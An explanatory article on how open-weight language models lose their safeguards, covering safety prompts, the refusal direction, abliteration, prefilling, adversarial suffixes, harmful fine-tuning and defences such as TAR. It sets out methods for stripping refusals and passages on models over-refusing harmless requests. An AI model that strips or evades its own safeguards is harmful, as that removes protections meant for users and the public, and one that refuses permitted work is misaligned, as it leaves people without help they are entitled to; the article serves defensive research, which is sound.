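# The limits of safety prompts, and defences against abliteration of language models

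## Where safeguards sit and who can change them

Open-weight language models, such as Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen, are models whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. Developers usually train these models to refuse harmful requests, and many also supply a safety prompt, which is a set of instructions in the model's input about what to refuse. But anyone who has the parameters on their own machine can delete the prompt and alter the model so that it no longer refuses. The best-known alteration, abliteration, removes an internal signal that refusal depends on.

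Suppose a developer is about to publish a model that has so far run only on the company's own servers, behind filters and with staff who watch for abuse. Which of these protections will still work after the model's files go online depends on where each one sits and what users can change. The easiest way to see both is to follow one request through the system.

### What happens to a request

When someone types a question into a chat service, the service's software wraps the text in a chat template, a fixed set of markers that show where the user's turn starts and ends and where the answer should begin. The software usually puts a system prompt before the question. This contains the operator's standing instructions, such as a name, a tone and topics to avoid, and is usually where a safety prompt goes. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words), so the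 safety prompt reaches it through the same input as the question.

The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, a vector, and passes it through a stack of layers. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, describe what each layer does as two additions. If $x$ is a token's vector on entering the layer, then

$$\tilde{x} = x + \mathrm{Attn}(x_{\text{so far}}), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = \tilde{x} + \mathrm{MLP}(\tilde{x}).$$

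The attention part (Attn) brings in information from the current token and earlier ones. The MLP, a small neural network inside the layer, then processes the result. Every layer reads from and adds to a running vector called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts this vector into probabilities for the next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

A language model's weights are the parameters it acquired in training. They are stored in a file and stay the same from one request to the next. Its activations are the numbers it computes from those weights while processing a particular text, so they change with every request.

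A refusal is an answer that opens with words like "I'm sorry". The model produces it because safety training, a further round of training, has shifted its weights to make such openings likely when a request is harmful. No component in this chain looks up a rule. Each new token depends on the tokens before it, so anyone who can write the first few words of the answer has a lot of influence over the rest. Prefilling means supplying that opening for the model to continue. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) included prefilling in the test suite for *INSEP*, a paper on defending models against abliteration, because it takes little effort and is widely available.

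### Input, weights and service

A safeguard can sit in the input, in the weights, or in the service around the model. Safety prompts are part of the input. Trained refusals are in the weights. Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data is also a safeguard at the level of the weights, since they then lack that knowledge. Safeguards in the service operate beside the model on the provider's side and include filters on questions and answers, rate limits, monitoring, identity checks, and the power to close an account.

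Users differ in how much of the system they control. A chat user controls only their own messages. An API customer is typically a business whose software sends requests to the provider's machines. It usually writes the system prompt too, and some providers also let it prefill answers or pay to fine-tune a copy of the model (train it further on the customer's own examples). Someone with the weights has the model file itself and can run it wherever they like.

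| Safeguard | Chat user | API customer | Holder of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety prompt | Cannot edit it; can write messages that work against it | Can usually write it or leave it out, apart from text the provider adds | Can delete it |
| Opening of the model's answer | Cannot set it | Can set it where the provider allows prefilling | Can set it |
| Refusals trained into the weights | Cannot alter them; can look for wording that gets past them | Can weaken them where the provider offers fine-tuning | Can remove them by harmful fine-tuning or abliteration |
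| Dangerous knowledge left out of training | Can paste some of it into a message | Can paste it in, or train on it where the provider offers fine-tuning | Can train it back in, given data and computing power |
| Filters on questions and answers | Cannot remove them | Cannot normally remove them | Can run the model without them |
| Monitoring, rate limits, account closure | Cannot remove them | Cannot remove them | Out of the developer's reach |
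| Later patches and withdrawal | Must accept them | Must accept them | Can keep the old copy |

As the right-hand column shows, none of the safeguards in the developer's service carry over to a downloaded model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes filters as still well worth releasing alongside a model, but trivial to disable for anyone who has access to it. A hospital that downloads a model to build a patient service will probably want the filter and keep it switched on. That protects the hospital's patients, but the filter has no effect on a downloader who never installs it.

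Developers also cannot recall an open-weight model once they have released it. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found the update excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. OpenAI could not do the same for every copy of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million downloads a month when they wrote. It could stop distributing the model, but existing copies would still work.

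Safeguards in a model's weights are copied along with the file, so most of the research on protecting open models concerns them. Casper and colleagues argue that somebody with enough data and enough further training can undo the safeguards of any model, and that a practical defence can at best make this sufficiently difficult. Tamper resistance, the degree to which a safeguard survives deliberate changes to weights or activations, is therefore a matter of how much effort it takes to remove the safeguard. A claim that a model "resists tampering" means little unless it specifies which changes the model resists, who makes them, and with how much effort.

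The middle column also calls for some caution. In several of the demonstrations that Casper and colleagues cite, people trained safeguards away through fine-tuning interfaces on hosted models, without downloading them. A provider that sells fine-tuning therefore gives its customers one of the powers in the right-hand column, though it can still inspect the training data and withdraw the result. The columns also describe access, which people can change. Anyone can download an open model, and some companies now sell access to abliterated ones, as SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* describes, so a customer can use an altered model without handling a weight file.

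### The refusal direction

Safety training changes billions of weights a little, and one might expect its effects to be hard to locate, let alone remove. Arditi and colleagues found otherwise in 2024. They studied 13 open chat models from five families, from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. For each model they recorded the residual stream on harmful instructions and on harmless ones, at the template markers between the end of the user's instruction and the start of the answer. They averaged each group and subtracted:

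$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}.$$

The refusal direction is a vector $r$ that points from the model's average activation on harmless requests to its average activation on harmful ones. Requests the model refuses differ along this direction from requests it answers.

A difference in averages proves little by itself, because harmful and harmless texts differ in many ways unrelated to refusal. Arditi and colleagues showed that $r$ affects refusal causally by changing the activations directly. When they erased the component along $r$, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful test instructions largely stopped refusing. Adding $r$ while the models processed harmless instructions made them refuse. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to give three physical benefits of yoga, saying the information could be dangerous.

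Abliteration makes the erasure permanent, by editing the weights so that the model can no longer write the refusal direction into its residual stream.

Abliterating an undefended model (one with ordinary safety training and no added defence) changes little besides its refusals, which is alarming for defenders. Llama-3 70B scored 79.9% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, before the edit and 79.8% after it. Accuracy did fall consistently on TruthfulQA (from 61.8% to 59.5% for the same model), which includes questions on misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, topics close to those that models refuse. Arditi and colleagues put the computing cost for a 70-billion-parameter model at under $5, and the method needs no examples of harmful answers.

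Attacks that work through the input can also suppress this signal. Adversarial suffixes are strings, usually meaningless to a human reader, that an attacker appends to a harmful request so that the model will answer it. In Qwen 1.8B, Arditi and colleagues found that one such suffix reduced the refusal direction's activation to roughly the level of a harmless request, while random strings of the same length left it high. The attention heads (sub-units of the model's attention layers) that contributed most to the direction shifted their attention from the instruction to the suffix. This was one suffix on one small model, so it is only a hint that prompt attacks and weight edits can work by suppressing the same direction.

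Arditi and colleagues called their result an existence proof and warned that it might not hold for larger or proprietary models. They also said it was unclear what the direction represents. The name "refusal direction" describes the effect of adding or removing the vector, which might represent something like "harm" or "danger".

### One direction or several

Their title has a single direction in it, and later researchers have gone after the word "single". The strongest challenge comes from Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*. In place of averaging activations, they set up an optimisation that searches for any direction with two properties: adding more of it makes refusal steadily more likely, and removing it makes the model answer harmful requests while its behaviour on harmless ones stays the same. They found whole regions of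 such directions. The regions have the shape of cones,

$$\Big\{\textstyle\sum_i \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\Big\} \quad \text{(without the zero vector)},$$

where the $b_i$ are perpendicular basis vectors, and any mixture of them with non-negative amounts also controls refusal. Cones of up to five dimensions appeared in all the models they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. The more dimensions they asked for, the more of the sampled directions worked badly, and this happened sooner in small models. Larger models seem to have room for more, perhaps because their residual streams are wider.

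Wollschläger and colleagues tested whether these could be several views of one mechanism. They showed that perpendicular directions are not automatically independent, since removing one of a pair weakened the other in later layers. They then imposed a stricter condition, under which removing either direction must leave the other's presence in the activations unchanged at every layer they compared. Several directions passed, though each further one was less effective than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, removing enough of them together had more effect than removing the averaged direction alone. They also trained suffixes to suppress one of the independent directions, and these got past the model's refusals 36% of the time. This suggests that ordinary input can affect the direction, and that the search hadn't just found a part of the activation space that the model doesn't use. They acknowledge that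 the search may have missed other kinds of mechanism, because they optimised every direction towards the same target answers.

Other work separates recognising harm from refusing. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Zhao and colleagues extracted one direction for harmfulness at the end of the user's instruction and another for refusal at the markers after it. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal while the activations still marked the request as harmful.

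*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of reasons for refusing. A model may turn down a request because it is harmful, lacks information, asks for something the model can't do, or treats the model as a person. Joad and colleagues computed a direction for each of 11 such categories in three models of about 7 to 9 billion parameters. The directions were clearly different, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Some pairs were close to perpendicular.

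Steering the model along any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect, however. On a balanced test set where the unmodified Gemma-2-9B refused half of the harmful prompts and half of the harmless ones, strong steering along each direction raised refusals to 92–100% for harmful prompts and 93–100% for harmless ones. The manner of refusing varied, from legal disclaimers to terse confusion. To find out why the effects were so similar, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, tools that break activations into many simpler features. They found a core of features common to the refusal types, along with more specialised ones.

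Removing directions gave less uniform results. Joad and colleagues took harmful prompts that each model normally refuses and measured the share it stopped refusing once they removed a direction. In Gemma, the share was at most 14.1% for any direction from a single category, but 81.1% for a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories. The corresponding figures for Llama-3-8B were 39.1% and 69.5%. In Qwen-7B, most single-category directions had little effect, but one reached 73.5%, and the mixture reached 87.1%. These numbers fit poorly with the 2024 result. The general safety direction in the set is the one closest to that of Arditi and colleagues, yet removing it stopped refusals for only 1.8% to 14.1% of the prompts. Elsewhere in the same paper, Joad and colleagues report that removing it made safety refusals collapse. The gap between mixed and single-category directions looks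 solid, but the individual percentages probably depend a good deal on how they built the test set.

Arditi and colleagues showed that one direction is enough to remove refusal in the models they tested. Wollschläger and colleagues gave good reasons to doubt that only one direction controls refusal. Both can be right, which resolves much of the dispute, and the common core that Joad and colleagues found would explain how. None of this has been settled for models much larger than those tested.

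The dispute hardly matters to an attacker facing an undefended model, who needs only one well-chosen direction, but it matters to a defender, whose defence must hold against every direction an attacker might find. Brugere and colleagues criticise earlier defences on these grounds. Those defences train a model to keep refusing after one estimated direction is removed, but the attacker can estimate the direction again, from other prompts or at another point in the model, and recover something usable. For the same reason, a developer who tests a defended model against a single estimate may overrate the defence. The steering experiments also rule out simply strengthening the refusal signal. Doing so would make the model safer but cause over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. At the strengths Joad and colleagues used, it led to the refusal of nearly every harmless request in the set.

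### How many altered models there are

Abliteration quickly spread beyond research. In May 2026, NPR reported in *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (WXXI News) that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, listed over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024. According to NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, they outnumber the models on the platform that had their safeguards removed by other methods. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) gives a figure of more than 6,500 for July 2026, but it includes models tagged "uncensored" or with the name of a removal tool, as well as those tagged "abliterated", so the difference between the two figures does not measure growth between May and July.

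Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a tool that automates abliteration, told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models since its release the year before, and that those models had been downloaded 13 million times. He also said he had stripped the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. The newspaper's report, which appeared in The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, offers no independent confirmation of these claims. The reporters did remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 themselves, in under ten minutes and without specialist hardware. Google responded that abliteration is "a known technical challenge facing all open models".

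These counts don't show how much harm the models cause. Many listings are variants of the same few models, one person can download a file many times, and copies that circulate outside the platform aren't counted. People run these models on their own computers, where the developer can't see what they ask. Some have legitimate reasons, such as security testing or, for police, simulating an attack. How much an altered copy matters depends heavily on the underlying model. Stokel-Walker reports that in Anthropic's tests, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, after the researchers had removed its safety restrictions, it complied with every harmful request.

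## Judging what a safety prompt can protect

Anyone who runs one of these altered models can still give it a safety prompt. Whether the prompt helps depends on how the model responds to it and who controls the prompt. A safety prompt can be fairly useful to an operator who wants a well-behaved assistant, but a developer who has published the weights can't rely on one to stop someone who wants harmful answers.

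### Ways of putting safety into the prompt

The simplest safety prompt is a paragraph in the system prompt. Meta gave Llama 2 a default system prompt with instructions to be as helpful as possible "while being safe" and to leave out harmful, unethical or illegal content. Qwen's default at the time was a single sentence telling the model that it was a helpful assistant. According to *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025), the later models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 have no default system prompt, and their providers recommend leaving it empty.

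Longer prompts specify what to decline and how. *Turning the Spell Around* (Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues, 2025), a paper on restoring refusals to models that have lost them, uses a prompt that lists categories of harmful request, rules out workarounds and hypothetical answers, and dictates the opening words of every refusal. Dictating the opening, the defender's counterpart to prefilling, probably accounts for much of the prompt's effect, since a model that has begun with "I am sorry" will usually go on to refuse.

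Self-Reminder, a 2023 method for protecting ChatGPT, surrounds the user's message with reminders to answer responsibly, so the last text in the model's input is the operator's, not the attacker's. *Why Not Act on What You Know?* (2025) describes several related methods. One puts sample refusals of harmful requests into the input for the model to imitate. Another tells the model to put safety first and to think before it answers. In self-examination, the operator's software asks the model whether a text is harmful and returns a stock apology instead if the answer is yes.

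In *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding* (2024), Zheng and colleagues trained a safety prompt instead of guessing at the best wording. They treated the prompt as a sequence of adjustable vectors and kept the model's weights fixed. They then tuned the vectors so that the model's internal representations of harmful requests moved towards refusal and those of harmless requests moved away from it. According to Arditi and colleagues' summary, the paper also found that ordinary safety prompts shift the model's activations in a different direction from the one that represents harmfulness. If so, a safety prompt makes the model more likely to refuse a request without making it represent the request as more harmful.

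All these methods work better if the model gives the operator's instructions more weight than the user's. Nothing guarantees that it will, because both arrive in one sequence of tokens. In 2024 Wallace and colleagues proposed training models to follow an explicit "instruction hierarchy", in which higher-priority instructions override conflicting lower-priority ones. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) lists later methods with the same aim, such as marking each part of the input by its source, or training models to ignore instructions embedded in data. This training changes the weights, so making a safety prompt more effective often starts with training the model better.

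### How reliably models follow system prompts

McCauley and colleagues at the security company HiddenLayer built 2,323 test cases in which two instructions conflict. In some, the system prompt set a rule, such as avoiding a certain word, topic or tool, and the user asked for something that broke it. Across 32 model configurations, models kept the rule 84.6% of the time on average. In the other cases, the conflicting instruction was in content that a tool returned, such as an email the model had to summarise, and the average fell to 69.6%. Overall scores ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%, so the average is a poor guide to any particular model.

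They also tried firmer wording. The middle level added clauses telling the model to ignore attempts to override the rule, and the strictest level added a scripted refusal. Firmer wording helped only some models. When the system prompt and the user conflicted, models did worst on rules about which tools they may call. This is a problem for operators who use a prompt to limit what an AI agent can do.

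A model may also follow a rule only because it would behave that way without it. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) controls for this by comparing how models respond when two conflicting instructions are both in the user's message with how they respond when one is in the system prompt. The test covered eight models and 41 conflicts over things like language, tone and formatting. Three models gave the system prompt extra authority, most clearly Gemma-4-31B, at +0.45 on the paper's measure. Two showed no effect of position. The other three, two Llama models and Qwen2.5-7B, followed the system prompt less often than the comparison predicted, by 0.15 to 0.29. When the user's message was written like a jailbreak, the two Llama models almost entirely stopped following the system prompt, while the three models that gave it extra authority showed no comparable drop.

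These tests mostly concern harmless rules, so they measure obedience to the operator and are weaker evidence about dangerous requests, where trained refusals also play a part. But obedience is what matters to many businesses. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) come closest to an operator's everyday problem in *OffTopicEval*. They wrote system prompts for 21 specialised assistants. Each prompt set out the assistant's role, what it should and shouldn't answer, how to resist attempts to override its instructions, and what to reply to anything out of scope. They then sent 20 open-weight models ordinary factual questions unrelated to the assistant's job, followed by the same questions rewritten to look relevant.

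| Model | Refused plain off-topic questions | Refused disguised off-topic questions | Answered on-topic questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 235B | 99.3% | 28.7% | 99.1% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 94.2% | 18.2% | 73.7% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 69.7% | 4.2% | 99.6% |
| Mistral 24B | 99.9% | 76.4% | 73.1% |

The figures are for English. Mistral 24B handled disguised questions far better than the other models but refused more than a quarter of the legitimate ones. Lei and colleagues summarise their results as failure rates of 12.24% on plain questions and 70.72% on disguised ones, but both numbers match the averages of only the first three models in the table. The 70.72 is also the drop in those models' refusal rate from plain to disguised questions, in percentage points, and their failure rate on disguised questions was about 83%.

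Lei and colleagues report that reminding the model of its system prompt brought gains of 41% for Llama-3.3 70B and 27% for Qwen-3 30B, while reminding it of the question brought gains of up to 23%. So the idea behind Self-Reminder can still help an operator, although a model that starts by refusing 4% of disguised questions needs to improve a great deal.

General encouragement seems to do less. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, a system prompt that urged models to follow instructions better brought no improvement. Some prompts that gave the model a persona made it less reliable, by up to 8.2% on the paper's main measure. The models' default system prompts tended to work best. An operator who adds a name and a character to an assistant should therefore test the rules again.

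### More caution, about the same judgement

A safety prompt can make a model more cautious without making it better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives every request a refusal score and refuses when the score exceeds 2. A borderline harmful request scores 1.5, so the model answers it. A programmer's harmless question about how to kill a frozen process scores 1.2 because the verb sounds violent, and the model answers that too. A safety prompt that adds 1 to each score raises them to 2.5 and 2.2, so the model now refuses both requests, and their scores are still 0.3 apart.

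Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested whether real prompts behave like this. They wrote prompts with eight different priorities, such as answering directly, refusing, or asking for clarification, each at three levels of clarity. They ran the same requests under every prompt on 13 models and analysed the refusals with signal detection theory, a statistical method for separating how well an observer tells two things apart from how readily the observer says "yes". Let $H$ be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and $F$ the share of harmless requests that it refuses. Then

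$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,],$$

where $z$ converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher $d'$ means that the model's refusals separate harmful from harmless requests better. A lower $c$ means that it refuses more readily, whatever the request. In the illustration, the safety prompt lowers $c$ and leaves $d'$ where it was.

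The 13 models largely behaved that way. All of them refused more readily under prompts that prioritised refusing (average $c$ = 0.302) than under prompts that prioritised answering (0.553). Clearer instructions also lowered average $c$, from 0.506 for vague prompts to 0.435 for prompts with explicit conditions and 0.363 for prompts that also gave a default for uncertain cases. Across these levels $d'$ went from 2.36 to 2.35 to 2.41, a change small enough to be chance. By the formulas above, a model with these average values would refuse about 75% of harmful requests and 4.6% of harmless ones under a vague prompt, and about 80% and 5.8% under a prompt with both conditions and a default. The harmless requests in the test touch on sensitive subjects, so false refusals should be rarer in everyday use.

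Prompts affected $d'$ a little, but the choice of model mattered far more. With other factors set aside, differences between models accounted for about 91% of the variation in $d'$, and differences between the eight priorities for about 8%. An operator whose assistant keeps confusing harmful and harmless questions will probably gain more from switching models than from rewriting the prompt. The prompt works well for setting how cautious the assistant should be, which differs between a homework helper for children and a tool for security researchers.

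The evidence is stronger for the open-weight models, which Gupta and Tanwisuth tested on 850 requests, than for the three frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, which they tested on only 28 to 30. An 8-billion-parameter model sorted the answers into refusals and other responses. When a human rater checked 105 answers from the frontier models, the rater agreed with the final automated labels on 72. Gupta and Tanwisuth also counted a clarifying question as a failure to refuse. Still, willingness to refuse shifted in the same direction when they compared models on matched sets of requests.

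### Why a prompt can't protect published weights

The case against relying on safety prompts for open-weight models has three steps:

1. Whoever runs the model writes the prompt.
2. A prompt works only through dispositions that training put into the weights.
3. If someone removes those dispositions, the prompt has nothing to act on.

Anyone who downloads a model can delete the developer's safety prompt or replace it with one that demands harmful answers. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* points out that people who host a model themselves may not need to change its weights at all. The developer can ask users to keep the prompt, perhaps in the licence, but can rarely make them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a policy report on open-weight AI, describes such licence terms as often hard to enforce. It gives the example of Meta's models, which the Chinese military allegedly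 used although the licence prohibited it.

The second step follows because a model's weights determine how it responds to a prompt. The same instruction can therefore have very different effects in two models, as the system prompt tests above showed. A model that never learned to refuse, or to follow instructions, would treat a safety prompt as more text to continue.

The third step involves abliteration. If the refusal score in the illustration is the strength of the activations along the refusal direction, abliteration makes every score 0, because it removes that component for every input. The borderline request that scored 1.5 without the prompt and 2.5 with it now scores 0 either way, and so does the most blatant request. No score exceeds the threshold of 2, so the model answers every request. The model still processes the prompt, but the prompt can no longer raise the score.

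The last step of this argument assumes that a safety prompt can cause refusals only through the refusal direction. Only an experiment can show whether that is true.

### Giving an abliterated model a safety prompt

Arditi and colleagues ran one in their 2024 paper. They abliterated several Llama-2 and Qwen chat models, then gave each model 159 harmful requests from the HarmBench test set under different system prompts. The table shows the attack success rate, which is the share of the requests that the model answered.

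| Abliterated model | No system prompt | Llama-2's safety prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 79.9% | 22.6% |
| Llama-2 13B | 61.0% | 6.9% |
| Llama-2 70B | 62.9% | 4.4% |
| Qwen 7B | 74.8% | 75.5% |
| Qwen 14B | 74.8% | 78.0% |

The argument holds up well for the Qwen models. Once the refusal direction was removed, both the safety prompt and Qwen's own one-sentence default prompt made almost no difference. But the argument's third step is wrong for the Llama-2 models. With the safety prompt in place, abliterated Llama-2 70B gave harmful answers to fewer than one request in twenty, so the prompt clearly still had something to act on.

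The wording can't be the whole explanation, because the same text worked on one family and failed on the other. Arditi and colleagues also tried 12 system prompts, ranging from detailed safety instructions to an empty prompt and no prompt, on the 7-billion-parameter model from each family. For Llama-2, the attack success rate averaged 30.0% with a standard deviation of 23.3 points, so it depended heavily on the prompt. For Qwen, it averaged 76.7% with a standard deviation of only 5.9 points. They suggest that Llama-2 may respond more strongly to system-level instructions in general, and call for a more systematic study.

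This could happen in at least two ways. Abliteration removes a signal tied to refusing but leaves the model able to follow instructions, and "do not include illegal content" is an instruction. A model that follows system prompts closely might obey it much as it would obey a rule to answer in French. Alternatively, the prompt may work through refusal directions that the edit missed, which would fit the evidence from Wollschläger and colleagues that several directions control refusal. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It also doesn't show that the model refused outright, because it counts harmful answers, and an evasive or harmless reply lowers that count just as a refusal does.

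The models in this test are also old. *How Language Models Choose Sides* found that two Llama models gave system prompts less authority than expected, which is a reason not to assume that every Llama behaves like Llama-2. Each operator would have to measure how much a safety prompt can do for an abliterated version of a current model.

Abu Shairah and colleagues offer related evidence from the Dolphin models, whose developers fine-tuned them to ignore safety rather than abliterating them. In one based on Qwen2.5 3B, the activations for harmful and harmless requests overlapped heavily, but they moved apart when the researchers added a safety prompt. The researchers then estimated a safety direction from the activations, strengthened it in the weights, and tested the model without the prompt. The share of harmful requests that the model refused rose from 50.0% to 86.0% when they had estimated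 the direction with the prompt present, but fell to 33.6% when they had estimated it without the prompt. So the prompt had brought out a usable signal that fine-tuning had left weak or dormant. This result doesn't carry over directly to abliteration, which removes a direction outright, and the researchers give no refusal rates for the prompt on its own.

This finding is compatible with Gupta and Tanwisuth's result that prompts barely improve discrimination. They measured refusals in ordinary instruction-tuned models, which already distinguish harmful from harmless requests fairly well. The Dolphin model had lost much of that separation, at least in the plotted activations, so a prompt had more to restore.

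This is useful to an honest operator. Suppose a security company picks an abliterated model because ordinary ones refuse to discuss malware, but still wants the model to refuse requests to attack outside targets. The company can write that rule into the system prompt, and a responsive model may well follow it. Lei and colleagues' off-topic tests also suggest this. A model that declines a harmless history question because its system prompt limits it to booking appointments is following an instruction, not reacting to danger. It is uncertain whether this ability survives abliteration. Joad and colleagues found a common core behind many reasons for refusing, and an edit that damages the core could weaken these refusals too. Running the off-topic tests on abliterated models would show how much of the ability remains.

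A safety prompt does not protect against a hostile user. The person who abliterated Llama-2 7B can also delete the prompt, which raises the attack success rate from 22.6% back to 79.9%. The third step of the argument should be that abliteration leaves the prompt with *less* to act on, and how much less depends on the model. The conclusion about hostile users still holds because the first step is enough to support it.

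HarmBench's rules call for testing a model with its default system prompt. Arditi and colleagues consider this sensible for a service whose users can't change the prompt, but less so when attackers have full access to the model. Abliterated Llama-2 70B answers 4.4% of harmful requests with that prompt and 62.9% without it. A developer following the rules could report only the lower figure, even though anyone who downloads the model can remove the prompt. Claims about an open-weight model's safety should therefore be backed by results without a safety prompt, and preferably with a hostile system prompt too.

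### On a hosted service

When the provider runs the model, however, as in a chat service, users can't delete the system prompt, which removes the main objection to relying on it. Writing a prompt takes almost no work compared with training, and the provider can change it within minutes. If users find a new way to misuse an assistant, the provider can add a rule, test it, and withdraw it if it causes too many false refusals. Retraining the model would take far longer and might disturb unrelated behaviour.

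A prompt can also change what kind of answer people get, while a filter usually has to pass an answer or block it. For example, a worried parent who asks which household chemicals are dangerous to mix needs useful safety advice more than a refusal. In Gupta and Tanwisuth's experiment, prompts that asked for clarifying questions raised their share of responses from 32.3% to 47.4%, and prompts that asked for safe alternatives raised their share from 2.8% to 6.8%.

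Users can still get past a safety prompt by disguising a request, writing text that competes with the operator's instructions, or planting instructions in material that the model reads. A provider therefore also needs other safeguards, such as classifiers that check questions and answers, and monitoring that detects repeated attempts. *IH-Benchmark* found that about 15% of users' conflicting requests succeeded on average. If a classifier caught four out of five of those, and its mistakes were independent of the model's, roughly 3% would get through. The true figure would be higher because the mistakes will overlap, since a request disguised well enough to get past the model may also get past the classifier. Monitoring lets the provider study the successful attempts and revise the prompt or the classifier.

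A developer who releases weights can no longer watch and correct in this way, but can still give honest operators a good starting point. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guideline from July 2025, acknowledges that misuse is hard to monitor after a model's release. Özcan and colleagues write that the code encourages developers of open-weight models to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation, and telling downstream users about the risks. The documentation should include a recommended safety prompt and the refusal rates the developer measured for harmful and harmless requests, with and without the prompt. The hospital that wants a careful assistant can then copy the prompt and test it on its own patients' questions. The developer should assume the prompt gives no protection when assessing how people might misuse the weights.

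## Training refusals to survive fine-tuning

A developer who can't rely on a prompt has to make the safeguards in the weights harder to remove. Most research on this concerns harmful fine-tuning, where someone trains a downloaded model further until it stops refusing or regains knowledge the developer tried to remove. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2025) presents the best-known defence, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance). TAR was better at stopping models from regaining dangerous knowledge than at preserving refusals, but later tests weakened the result on dangerous knowledge.

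### Why ordinary safety training comes off so easily

Fine-tuning starts from example prompts paired with the answers the trainer wants. The training software computes a loss, which is high when the model gives those answers a low probability. It then uses the gradient of the loss to adjust every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Each update is called a step, and researchers often describe the size of an attack in steps.

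Ordinary refusal training stops working after a handful of fine-tuning steps. One reason is that models already pick up a lot of harmful knowledge from their original training text, so the attacker has little to teach them. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) point out in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that attackers' fine-tuning often just removes the refusals that block access to this knowledge.

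A model that refuses firmly also gives the attacker a strong training signal. Suppose a model can only refuse or answer, and answers with probability $p = \sigma(s)$, where $s$ is an internal score and $\sigma$ converts scores to probabilities. An attacker who wants answers minimises $-\log p$, whose slope is

$$\frac{d}{ds}(-\log p) = -(1-p).$$

The slope is steepest when $p$ is close to 0, meaning the model almost always refuses. With an invented step size of 1, a model that answers 1% of the time reaches about 60% in six steps. Real models have billions of weights instead of one score, but a low rate of harmful answers at release is still weak evidence of how fast that rate can rise.

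Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) make the point more generally in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*. Let $S(\theta)$ measure a forbidden ability in a model with weights $\theta$, and let $g$ be the gradient from the attacker's data. One small step of size $\eta$ changes the ability by

$$\Delta S \approx -\eta\,\langle \nabla S(\theta),\, g\rangle.$$

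Most safeguards lower $S(\theta)$ and leave the right-hand side unchanged. Li and colleagues tested this with unlearning, training meant to remove knowledge from a model. They used four unlearning methods to suppress answers about 20 authors in a Qwen model with 2 billion parameters, then fine-tuned the model on other facts about the same authors. A score for how readily the model reproduced those facts rose from 0.032 to 0.257 under one method and from 0.112 to 0.326 under another. The model still learned the new facts, although suppression lowered the final scores somewhat.

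### How TAR works

In TAR, the developer attacks the model during training and adjusts it until the attacked copies still behave safely. The technique comes from meta-learning, which normally looks for starting weights from which a model can learn new tasks quickly. TAR looks for starting weights from which harmful tasks are hard to learn. The procedure is as follows:

1. Install a safeguard. For refusals, ordinary refusal training will do. For dangerous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues train the model so that its residual stream on hazardous text points towards fixed random vectors, one for each token, while they keep training it on ordinary text.
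2. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy on harmful data for 64 steps, as an attacker would. This is the inner loop.
3. At intervals along those 64 steps, compute a tamper-resistance loss, which is high if the copy has become harmful.
4. Change the original weights, from before the attack, in the direction that lowers this loss while preserving ordinary ability. Throw the copy away and go back to step 2. This is the outer loop.

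In symbols, the developer solves

$$\min_\theta \;\; \lambda_{\mathrm{TR}}\; \mathbb{E}_{A}\big[L_{\mathrm{TR}}(A(\theta))\big] \;+\; \lambda_{\mathrm{retain}}\, L_{\mathrm{retain}}(\theta),$$

where $A$ is a simulated attack drawn at random, $A(\theta)$ is the set of weights it produces, and the two $\lambda$s set the balance. In words, the aim is to find weights that stay safe on average after an attack and still make a good model before one. The retain term is

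$$L_{\mathrm{retain}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[L_{\mathrm{LM}}(\theta, x) + \lVert h_\theta(x) - h_{\theta_0}(x)\rVert^2\big].$$

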